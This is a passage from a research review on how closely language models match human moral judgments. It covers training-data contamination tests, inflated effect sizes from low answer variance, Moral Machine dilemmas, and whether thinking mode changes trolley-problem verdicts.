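None of the correlations is significant, and Wu and colleagues conclude that recognising a study does not seem to affect how well a model matches people. But the data don't rule out a modest effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.26. At the upper end, title recall would account for about 7% of the variation across experiments in how well the model matches people. All three correlations are positive, but they come from largely the same experiments, so they are not independent results.

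Naming a paper's title is also a narrow test of exposure. A model could describe the chairman story and its result in detail but fail to produce the title of Knobe's paper, *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. The similarity score adds noise because a wrong title gets some credit for letters it happens to share with the right one. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The test also compares different experiments, and agreement varied widely even between experiments in the same paper, so differences in design could easily mask the influence of memory.

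The result is also hard to apply to moral psychology. Moral judgment is one of five topic groups in CogGym, and most of the experiments concern other subjects, such as physical reasoning or what people infer about one another's beliefs. Probably few of them have been discussed as much as the trolley problem. The null result is moderate evidence that recognising a study makes little difference in cognitive science generally, but weak evidence about the most famous moral dilemmas.

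### Measuring how predictable the text is

A model that has memorised a text can predict its wording, even if it can't name the source. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models*, use this in a method called LogProber. The researcher feeds a question to a model and records the probability it gives to each successive token. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities produces a curve that starts at zero and falls. With an unfamiliar question, most tokens are somewhat surprising, so the curve keeps falling. With a memorised question, the first few words are enough to identify the text. The model then gives each remaining token a probability close to 1, whose logarithm is close to 0, and the curve flattens. LogProber fits this formula to the curve, after dividing by the number of tokens:

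f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here x is the position in the question, A is the depth at which the curve levels off, and B is how quickly it gets there. A memorised question should have a low A and a high B.

Yax and colleagues tried this on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with intuitive but wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. They compared seven old puzzles with seven new ones of the same structure, written after the model's training. Log B averaged 3.38 for the old puzzles and 0.37 for the new ones. If x runs from 0 at the start of a question to 1 at its end, a curve with the old puzzles' average log B completes about 95% of its fall in the first tenth of the question, compared with about 18% for the new puzzles' average.

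They then deliberately contaminated a small Llama model by fine-tuning it on the new puzzles, showing it each one 30 times. LogProber detected the contamination when the model had learned to predict the questions, but missed it when the training covered only the answers, even though the model had learned those answers thoroughly. This is a serious limitation for moral vignettes, because developers often train assistants to predict only the response. If a company trained a model to give approved answers to new dilemmas, LogProber could fail to detect this.

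LogProber also can't detect whether a model knows a finding from text worded differently from the question. Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, applied the method to their training collection and found no evidence of contamination, but they had transcribed the experiments by hand, so much of the wording would have been new to the model even if it knew the experiments. The method also needs the probability of each token in the question, which many providers of commercial models don't supply.

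Other methods look at the answers instead, such as CDD, which treats a model as contaminated if it keeps giving nearly the same answer. Yax and colleagues found that CDD raised false alarms on a test of general knowledge, because a model can also be consistent when it is simply confident. CDD would probably do no better on moral vignettes, since models often repeat one verdict even when the story is new.

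### Changing the words

If a model only remembers a text, changing the wording should disrupt its answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. But when the researchers rephrased the problems or changed the numbers in them, the models trained on the originals solved almost none, just like the models trained without them.

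This shows that rewording can expose verbatim memory. However, these models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't do the mathematics, so they had no general ability to use when the wording changed. A much larger model that has learned how people judge the footbridge case could give the usual verdict in any wording. If a model's verdict stays the same after a rewording, then, it doesn't depend on the exact text, but the model may still have learned the finding.

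A drop in accuracy after rewording is also ambiguous, because the new version may be harder. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, described the main subject of each question indirectly instead of naming it. Accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from about 62% to 42% across six models. They attribute such drops to reliance on familiar wording, but indirect descriptions also take extra reasoning to work out. The test included only about 17 moral questions.

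*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reversed the usual test by keeping most of the words and changing the meaning. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios on which Dillion and colleagues had found almost perfect agreement between GPT-3.5 and people. They altered each one slightly, sometimes by a single letter. A total of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. These examples show the average ratings before and after the change:

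| Original | Altered | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finds a briefcase and looks for its owner | … for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigns to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Takes a shortcut in a marathon to win | Runs on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
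| Sets traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's average changed sign in eight of the 30 scenarios, but GPT-4o-mini's never did. The next table gives the average size of the shift, regardless of direction, followed by three correlations across the scenarios.

| | Average shift | Own original and altered ratings | Altered ratings and people's original ratings | Altered ratings and people's altered ratings |
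|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The last two columns are the clearest evidence that the models relied on surface similarity. The models' ratings of the altered scenarios were closer to people's ratings of the original scenarios than to people's ratings of the altered ones. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better than the two GPT models. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, the correlation between original and altered ratings for Llama and Centaur did not differ significantly from the correlation for people. However, a separate regression analysis found that these two models responded differently from people.

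A model can rely on surface similarity without remembering the scenarios. One that had never read about the elder's beard could still give a low rating because cutting off someone's beard sounds like an assault. The researchers had also reworded the original scenarios, changing "You see a man lashing his pony" to "Person X lashed his pony", and all four models' ratings still correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. The models therefore didn't need the exact published text. More likely, they had learned which kinds of phrases go with good and bad ratings, and gave too little weight to the word that changed the meaning.

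Other things may also have contributed. A model might treat "to shave him" as a misprint for "to shame him", although the prompt warned that strange wording was not an error. The prompt also included example scenarios with ratings, and if most of those ratings were near the ends of the scale, the models may have learned to avoid the middle. Some ratings may reflect a different moral judgment rather than a misreading. For example, one altered scenario describes someone who turns down a job making cancer treatments because they don't believe in what the company stands for, and a model could rate that highly as acting on principle. But a different moral judgment probably doesn't explain rating it deeply unethical to run a marathon on the proper course.

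People's ratings also shifted more than the models' partly because people disagreed about the altered scenarios. This disagreement moved many of their averages close to zero, an effect that a model can't reproduce if it gives almost the same rating every time. People also missed some of the changes or read them charitably. For example, they gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", down from 3.32 for helping him across it.

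GPT-4o-mini did respond somewhat to meaning. Just over half of its total movement came from four scenarios, including the one with traps for rats, and in all four it moved in the same direction as people. The four models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may respond to such changes more reliably. The experiment shows that a model can agree closely with people on published scenarios and still make large errors on slightly different ones, but it doesn't show how common these errors are today.

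### Stories and results that came too late to be read

Models can't rely on familiar wording when the stories are new. In dilemmas that Fränken and colleagues generated with a language model, GPT-4 and Claude-2 still treated harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. But a new story can repeat an old plot, and a model that has learned this distinction from philosophers' writing can apply it to any plot. Stories written by a language model may also resemble the text that it and similar models were trained on.

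Testing a model on studies that were unpublished when its training ended is a better safeguard against recall of results. In Ashokkumar and colleagues' test, GPT-4's predictions remained accurate on such studies. But this approach depends on knowing when training ended, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models to rate words, cautions that researchers may not be able to verify the date a company reports. For models with fully open training data, it recommends searching the data directly. A search can find copies of a vignette, but it is harder to find every passage that discusses the same case in other words.

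### A design to separate memory from generalization

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, offers a useful template, although none of its experiments are about moral judgment. In one, a model had to judge the length of lines after five other participants had all given the same wrong answer. This is Solomon Asch's classic test of conformity. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the task used either Asch's lines or invented strings of symbols. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed as follows:

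| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Asch's lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| Invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |

Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in these four conditions. But when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, the larger one conformed 46.2% of the time with Asch's lines and 3.8% with the invented symbols. This is what one would expect if it was recalling Asch's experiment. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then went along with the group. Knowledge of the experiment therefore seems to have affected its answers only when the prompt named the experiment. But the name also gives a hint of what the researcher expects, and Bose notes that the model may have been following this hint.

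New materials can also change an effect for reasons unrelated to whether a model remembers the original experiment. Bose tested anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on an estimate. The suggested number had no effect on estimates of real quantities but almost completely determined estimates of invented ones. A model that knows the real quantity can ignore the suggestion, but it has no other information about an invented one. Researchers therefore need human answers to the same new materials.

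For moral dilemmas, a researcher could start with published trolley cases, the same cases in new wording, and about 30 new plots with the same causal structure. Each would need a version in which the death is a means and one in which it is a side effect, differing as little as Thomson's loop does with and without the heavy weight. Half of the prompts would name the trolley problem or the principle involved. Both people and models would judge every story. The part of a model's effect due to familiarity could then be estimated as

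familiarity = (M_published − M_new) − (H_published − H_new)

where M is the effect of means in the model and H is the same effect in people. Suppose the effect in the model is 3.0 points for published cases and 1.2 for new plots, while in people it is 1.5 and 1.0. The estimate is 1.8 − 0.5, or 1.3 points. The model's 1.2 points on new plots would be evidence of generalization. The reworded cases would show what the familiarity depends on. An effect that stayed near 3.0 points would point to knowledge of the case rather than its wording, while a drop towards 1.2 would point to memory of the text.

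Researchers should add stories for which a model would give one verdict from memory and the opposite verdict from careful reading. In one such story, the bystander pushes the man out of the trolley's path. A model that objects to this push is relying on the familiar case, in which the man is pushed into the trolley's path, even if its other answers closely match people's.

This design would still not separate the influence of a published finding from that of general discussion. To do that, a researcher could write new dilemmas and collect people's judgments of them. The researcher would then fine-tune one copy of an open model only on the dilemmas, another only on reports of how people judged them, a third only on arguments about them, and a control copy on unrelated text of the same length. Every copy would be tested on those dilemmas and on a second set with the same structure. If the copy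 trained on the reports showed a larger effect than the control only on the first set, it would have memorised the results. If the effect was also larger on the second set, the copy would have learned something general from them. Varying how often the texts are repeated, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, would show how many repetitions it takes to change a model's verdicts.

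## Why effects in models are often larger and more uniform than in people

A model may exaggerate a published finding that appeared in its training data, but exaggerated effects also occur in experiments that are less likely to have appeared there. An effect can be larger in a model than in people because the model's average answers differ more between conditions or because its answers vary less around each average. A model's answers can also all shift toward what it has learned to treat as the right response.

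### How low variation looks like a strong effect

Cohen's d divides the difference between two mean answers by the standard deviation of the answers, so a high value can come from a large difference or from little spread. Suppose people rate two acts for praiseworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares their ratings with those of three invented models.

| | Averages | Standard deviation | Difference in points | d |
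|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 and 5.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model with a larger difference | 3.0 and 6.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Model with less spread | 4.0 and 5.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Model shifted toward approval | 5.0 and 6.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The model with less spread has the same averages as people, but its d is eight times as large. The model whose ratings are shifted toward approval has the same d as people, although both of its averages differ from theirs. If its ratings shifted further, both averages would approach 7 and the difference between them would shrink.

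A simple correction is to divide the difference between the model's average ratings by people's standard deviation instead of the model's. In Chu and colleagues' experiment on car crashes, this reduces the d for GPT-4's extra blame of the machine from 0.99 to 0.38, much closer to people's 0.27. The d values of up to 5.97 that Almeida and colleagues found for hindsight may be inflated in the same way.

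### 156 experiments on three models

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) is the largest study to separate differences between conditions from the spread of answers. It reran the 156 vignette experiments in 50 articles drawn at random from five psychology and management journals, collecting as many answers from each model as the original study had participants. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the original direction.

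| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Significant main effects where people showed none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Average effect size (Fisher's z) | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Difference between averages, compared with people | +147% | +271% | +234% |
| Standard deviation, compared with people | −45% | −52% | −44% |

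The average effect in people was about 0.27 in Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.5. On the same conversion, the models' averages were about 1.1 for GPT-4, 1.4 for DeepSeek and 1.9 for Claude.

The last two rows show that the models had both larger differences between averages and less spread than people. Cui and colleagues conclude that the larger differences contributed more, but exactly how much each contributed is uncertain. Together, the two changes would multiply GPT-4's d by about 4.5 (2.47 / 0.55), but its average z implies that d only doubled. An average of percentage changes gives great weight to studies in which people's difference was tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's increase runs from 69% to 226%. The figures for spread may slightly understate the reduction, because the team had to leave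 out cases in which every answer was identical. With GPT-4, these were mostly ethical scenarios.

The team also had to rewrite the prompts for 35.3% of the studies, often because the model had overlooked the detail that the experiment varied. Emphasising that detail could have enlarged its effect, but the gap between GPT-4's effect sizes and people's was no larger in these studies than in the others. Exposure to the original articles in training doesn't clearly explain the results either. GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of the main effects from before 2022 and 68.2% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

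For anyone who wants to use models as participants, the most worrying results are the significant effects in models that did not appear in people. Cui and colleagues suggest that models, which don't get tired or distracted, may reveal subtle effects that are lost in the noise of human data. A simpler explanation is that almost any change of wording moves a model's average a little, and small shifts are significant when answers vary little. With 100 answers per condition and a standard deviation of 2, a difference must reach about 0.55 points to be significant, but with a standard deviation of 0.25, 0.07 points is enough.

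A significant result from GPT-4 is weak evidence that people would show the effect. Across all main effects, 80.6% were significant in GPT-4 and 73.4% in people. GPT-4 gave significant results in 67.8% of the cases where people did not. Together, these figures imply that it gave significant results in about 85% of the cases where people did. If an effect starts with a 50% chance of existing in people, a significant result from GPT-4 raises that chance only to about 56%.

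In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which tested findings about the effects of media, simulated participants also reproduced interactions less often than main effects (6 of 22, compared with 84 of 111). Interactions are harder to replicate in people too, so this may not be a weakness specific to models.

### Near-unanimous answers in GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, showed an extreme version of reduced spread. Park and colleagues ran 14 studies from the Many Labs 2 replication project on it and could not analyse six as planned, because at least 99% of the answers to a central question were the same. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model responded to questions of opinion as if each had one right answer. To test whether these answers were stable, they reversed the order of the options. The table shows the percentage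 giving each answer.

| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man off the footbridge is permissible | 17 | 0 | under 1 |
| The chairman deserves the most blame for the harm | 49 | 100 | 94 |
| I would choose a film star's kiss over $50 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| I would choose a 1% chance of the kiss over a 1% chance of $50 | 47 | 100 | 54 |
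| I am politically conservative | 23 | over 99 | 0 |

Uniform answers do not always reflect a settled view. When the order of the options was reversed, GPT-3.5's footbridge verdict was stable, but its stated political identity changed. It nearly always chose whichever extreme came last, so 99.3% of its answers became "strongly liberal". Its praise for the chairman who helps the environment also changed, from the highest rating in 99.2% of answers to no praise in 96.3%.

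Reduced spread also produced very large effect sizes in some of the studies that Park and colleagues could analyse. People tend to judge an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. This effect had a d of 0.78 in people and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. Low variation can also inflate effects in the wrong direction. In another study, students judged whether a teacher would call on someone who had come to class unprepared. People rated this slightly more likely than if the student had prepared (d = 0.18), while GPT-3.5 rated it much less likely (d = −2.49).

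This model is old, but *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports the same difficulty with GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. For some studies, no effect size could be calculated because the model kept giving the same answer.

### Ratings that agree in order but not in level

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations by text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people. Wu and Dreher describe the correlation between people and models as almost perfect, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the ratings differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, which widened the gap between good and bad acts.

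The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one model gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. Wu and Dreher call this a much narrower range, but the models' ratings were also more extreme, so "coarser" is a better description. Part of the gap may come from averaging, since the average of many whole-number ratings can be 2.37 or 2.41, whereas a model asked for a single score will usually give a round number. Coarse ratings are still a problem for vignette experiments, because a model may give exactly the same score to two versions of a story that people judge slightly differently.

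An effect can also disappear when a model's answers shift toward an ideal. In Cui and colleagues' studies, GPT-4 reproduced 76.8% of main effects when race was not involved but only 41.5% when it was. Cui and colleagues suggest that training taught the model to give socially desirable answers. If people treat two job applicants differently because of race and a model rates both the same, the model's answers are fairer than the participants' but do not reproduce the effect.

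### Whom a self-driving car should spare

In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The dilemmas vary features such as the number of people, their age and whether they are crossing legally. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) generated 50,000 of these dilemmas and gave them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 received 10,000. Most of the models preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than people's. Takemoto concluded that models may make more uncompromising decisions than people.

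bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended this to 52 models. They measured each preference by its average marginal component effect. When a dilemma sets humans against pets, and p is the probability of saving the humans, the effect is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

People's value of about 0.6 means they saved the humans 80% of the time, and GPT-4's value of over 0.9 means it did so more than 95% of the time. GPT-4's values were also higher than people's for saving the larger group (over 0.9 compared with 0.6) and for saving women over men (0.4 compared with 0.1). But models did not exaggerate every human preference. GPT-4o favored the young less strongly than people did (0.2 compared with 0.5), and several Claude 3 and 3.5 models favored less fit people, whom human participants tended to sacrifice.

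A crowd can have a value of 0.6 even if every member's preference is absolute. This would happen if 80% of people always saved the humans and the other 20% always saved the pets. GPT-4's choices are more one-sided than the average of millions of choices by different people, but we can't tell from these figures whether they are more one-sided than a typical person's.

Some of the models' apparent preferences came from the way the researchers presented the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that Takemoto's program had not distributed the features evenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2". About 75% of the options involving the larger group had the same label. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to have a group-size preference with a strength of 0.5 (0.75 − 0.25).

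Oh and Demberg regenerated the dilemmas with an even distribution and retested several models. The larger models still had preferences, but these differed from the ones Takemoto found on many features. They then varied the format for four open models in ways that should not matter, such as swapping the labels, adding separators or turning an instruction into a question. Llama 3.1 70B, the most stable of the four, gave the same answer across all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. It was most consistent when choosing between humans and pets, and between more and fewer lives. In dilemmas where the only difference was gender, 70% of its answers changed on average.

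The 52-model study followed Takemoto's earlier method, so its weaker preferences, such as those about gender or fitness, could partly be artifacts. GPT-4's two strongest preferences, for saving larger groups and for saving humans over pets, are harder to explain this way. In Takemoto's dilemmas, the label that usually went with larger groups also usually went with pets, so a bias toward either label would have strengthened one preference and weakened the other. GPT-4 was above 0.9 on both.

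### Possible causes

Fine-tuning toward preferred answers could produce all three departures. Suppose that 60% of people would say "yes" to one version of a question, and that the training text reflects this. If p is the probability that the model gives to "yes", pretraining minimises

−(0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p))

and the minimum is at p = 0.6, which matches people. Now suppose that later training gives the model a point whenever a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The expected score is

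0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1, so the best strategy is always to say "yes". If only 40% of people say "yes" to another version of the question, the best strategy there is always to say "no". A difference of 20 percentage points has become 100, and the variation within each version has gone. If raters also prefer kinder or more cautious answers than they would give themselves, the model's answers will shift toward an ideal. In practice, developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its original probabilities, which makes the change less extreme.

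Such training could have this effect, but the evidence that it does is incomplete. The comparisons of base and fine-tuned models on side effects and inaction are consistent with it, though base models may simply be bad at answering the questions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which ran nine experiments from operations management on 11 models, attributes the models' ability to reproduce human effects at all to instruction tuning. Fine-tuning might therefore help a model show an effect and also make its answers too uniform. Uniform answers can also appear before any training on human preferences. In Oh and Demberg's tests, a version of the open model OLMo fine-tuned only on example answers chose "Case 2" in 99.0% of dilemmas, compared with 95.8% for the version with preference training, though this was a bias toward a label rather than toward a moral verdict.

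Sampling one model instead of many people must account for some of the missing spread. In a group, ratings vary because people disagree with one another and because each person is somewhat inconsistent:

total variance = variance between people + variance within a person

In the first table, people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, so their variance is 4. If disagreement between people accounts for 3 of that 4, repeated ratings by one typical person have a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The same one-point difference then gives a d of 1.0 instead of 0.5. But removing disagreement can't explain why models' averages also lie further apart. Some individuals show a larger difference than the group and others a smaller one, but the average of their differences is exactly the group's difference.

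Models also use rating scales differently than people do. Wu and Dreher asked five models to rate how far a sense of duty had motivated a doctor who reported fraud. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the maximum rating of 6 on all three questions about duty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings did not vary at all in two conditions. Rounding can also distort effects. Rounding leanings of 3.4 and 3.6 to ratings of 3 and 4 makes the difference between them five times as large, while rounding 3.6 and 4.4 to 4 removes the difference. Because rounding enlarges some differences and shrinks others, it's unlikely to be the main reason models' effects are larger on average.

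Fine-tuning is the most plausible explanation for the larger differences, but nobody has isolated its effect. A researcher could do so by measuring an open model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" after pretraining, after training on example answers and after training on preferences. The explanation would have much better support if the difference between two versions of a story widened mainly at the last stage and the model answered control questions about the task correctly at all three.

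### Attempts to restore the spread

The most common way to get more varied answers from a model is to give it personas, but demographic details alone do little. Park and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to answer the footbridge question as people of randomly chosen age, ethnicity, religion and education, and all 982 answers were still that the push was impermissible. In Wu and Dreher's experiment, a 15.7-year difference in a persona's age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale.

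Adding personality may work better. In a pilot study reported in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier gave models personas that included psychological traits such as the Big Five personality dimensions. The average variance of the answers became 2.4 times as large (a rise of about 55% in standard deviation). The share of studies in which the models agreed with Many Labs 2 on an effect's significance and direction rose from 7.7% to 37.5%, which is a clear improvement but still low. More variance is also useful only if it appears where people disagree, and average variance doesn't show whether it does.

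Raising the temperature makes answers more varied without making them more like people's. Suppose a model gives "impermissible" a probability of 0.99 in the footbridge case. At a temperature of about 2.9, this falls to 0.83, the share of people in Many Labs 2 who gave that answer. But the same temperature lowers 0.99 to 0.83 on questions where 99% of people agree.

The experimental evidence on temperature is limited. Cui and colleagues reran 64 effects on GPT-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and found average effect sizes (as correlations) of 0.17, 0.15 and 0.16. Lowering the temperature from its usual setting made little difference, but they did not test whether raising it would. DeepSeek ran at 1.3 throughout the main study, and its standard deviations were still 44% below people's.

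A researcher can also ask the model to estimate how people's answers would be distributed, as Wu and colleagues did because repeated answers varied so little. If the model's estimate is that 20% of people would give a rating of 4, 50% a 5 and 30% a 6, the implied average is 5.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7. This method avoids treating repeated samples as different people, and it can predict disagreement that the model's own answers never show. However, the result is a forecast of other people's judgments rather than the model's own judgment, and for a famous dilemma it may just reproduce the published percentages. The estimate also contains no individual respondents, so it can't show how people's answers to one question relate to their answers to another.

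## Whether thinking longer changes the verdict as it does in people

Users can often turn a model's chain of thought on or off, a setting called thinking mode. In Himmelreich's tests, models that reason usually accepted pushing the man off the footbridge more often than models that don't. An influential theory in moral psychology predicts a similar effect in people who take time to deliberate. But the human evidence for that theory is mixed, and a model that thinks longer differs in important ways from a person who does.

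### Greene's two processes

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory holds that two processes compete when people judge a case like the footbridge. A fast emotional response objects to harming someone directly, especially by personal force. A slower process, which takes effort, compares the consequences, here one death with five. Pulling a lever provokes little emotion, so in the switch case the emotional response barely competes with the comparison of outcomes. Philosophers call judgments based on duties and rules deontological and those based on outcomes consequentialist, though most of this research calls the latter utilitarian.

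The theory makes predictions that experimenters can test. Time pressure and cognitive load (a second task that occupies attention) should hinder the slow process and make people less willing to push the man. Weakening the emotional response should make them more willing. None of this should matter much for the lever. If A is the share of people who accept an action, the theory predicts a positive value for

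[A(push, slow) − A(push, fast)] − [A(lever, slow) − A(lever, fast)]

Suppose 35% of people accept the push when they have plenty of time and 20% do under time pressure, while 85% and 84% accept the lever. Extra time raises acceptance by 15 points for the push and 1 point for the lever, so the result is the difference, 14 points. If extra time only made people readier to say "yes" to anything, acceptance of both would rise by about the same amount and the result would be near zero.

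### Mixed evidence in people

Greene and colleagues (2001) used brain imaging and found more activity in areas linked to emotion when people judged personal dilemmas. Those who approved of the harm took longer to answer. *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (Koenigs and colleagues, 2007) found that six patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion accepted personal harms for a greater good more often than other people did. *Time and Moral Judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) found that people who had to answer within eight seconds gave fewer utilitarian answers when a strong rule conflicted with a better outcome.

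Other results are less favorable. McGuire and colleagues, in *A Reanalysis of the Personal/Impersonal Distinction in Moral Psychology Research* (2009), traced the 2001 response-time pattern to a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harm. Greene and colleagues, in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2008), had people watch for a particular digit while they judged. This made utilitarian answers slower but no less common.

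In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested time pressure and cognitive load on more than 1,400 people in three countries, and neither changed judgments of trolley dilemmas. In *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer under a deadline and with a memory task, then to answer again without either. Most people whose second answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time.

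So it is uncertain whether thinking longer changes people's verdicts. A model whose verdicts stay the same with and without thinking would contradict Greene's theory but match the result of the largest of these experiments.

### Fast and slow answers in a model

The obvious way to study fast and slow judgment in a language model is to compare answers given immediately with answers given after a chain of thought. A model that answers immediately makes only one pass through its layers between the end of the question and the first token of the answer. Each token of reasoning adds another pass, which can use what the earlier passes produced.

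The analogy between models and people is imperfect in several ways. Greene's theory describes two processes, one emotional and one that compares outcomes. In a model, the same network produces both the immediate answer and the reasoning, and the immediate answer is not necessarily the more rule-bound one. A model trained on decades of writing about trolley problems may have learned to favor five lives over one immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

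An experimenter also can't hurry a model. Telling it to answer quickly changes the prompt, but each token still gets the same amount of computation. Developers train thinking modes heavily on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers. If thinking made a model more utilitarian, the cause could be that this training made it more likely to calculate.

### The same model with thinking off and on

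The most direct comparison is *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which gave 100 scenarios to five models with thinking switched off and on. Only 15 were trolley problems. The others included violations of the moral foundations, current controversies such as autonomous weapons, and sets of stories that differed only in wording or in who was involved. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each answer.

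| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdicts changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably chance. Within a single mode, a model's three answers disagreed on as many as 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model gives one verdict two-thirds of the time, the majorities of two separate sets of three answers differ 38% of the time, so seven such scenarios would produce two or three changed verdicts even if thinking had no effect. Claude and Gemini changed fewer verdicts than that, while DeepSeek and Qwen changed more. DeepSeek and Qwen also wrote the most, but five models are too few to show that longer reasoning changes more verdicts. Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens, about two sentences,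 which hardly counts as deliberation, and Gemini's thinking could only be set to a minimum, not switched off.

The study reports how often the models named each moral theory with and without thinking, but not whether the changed verdicts became more utilitarian. DeepSeek named utilitarianism in 43% of its answers without thinking and 48% with it. GPT-5.5 named both utilitarianism and deontology slightly more often with thinking, and the other three models hardly changed. None of these shifts was statistically significant.

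The models agreed with each other about as much with thinking as without it. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with it. Some increase was likely even if thinking had no effect, because these scenarios were selected for disagreement. Similarly, agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could not rise, and it fell on four of them. Across all 100 scenarios, the average rose only from 9.0 to 9.1 pairs.

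Thinking may have made judgments more even-handed. Ten of the scenarios came in three versions that varied a detail such as nationality or religion. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without thinking and on one with it, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. Differences of one or two scenarios are only weak evidence.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning and general-purpose models on 27 trolley scenarios, many of them deliberately absurd. With thinking on, Qwen and Gemini each answered "yes" to pulling the lever 7 percentage points more often. Each model answered each prompt only once, so if these rates come from the 27 scenarios in their plain form, 7 points is about two scenarios. The paper also has mistakes that call for caution. Its lists of models don't match, and it describes a rise from 56% to 59% in Claude Sonnet's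 agreement with the public as a decrease.

Even if thinking reliably raised the rate of "yes" answers, that would not show that it makes models more utilitarian. In one scenario, pulling the lever saves a good citizen by killing a criminal, so one person dies either way. In another, it saves a rich man at the cost of a million-dollar bribe. More "yes" answers in these cases may only mean that the models are more willing to act. Ding and colleagues also told the models to follow particular moral outlooks, which had a much larger effect than thinking. The average rate of "yes" was 31% under loyalty to family and 82% under utilitarianism.

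### Reasons before and after the verdict

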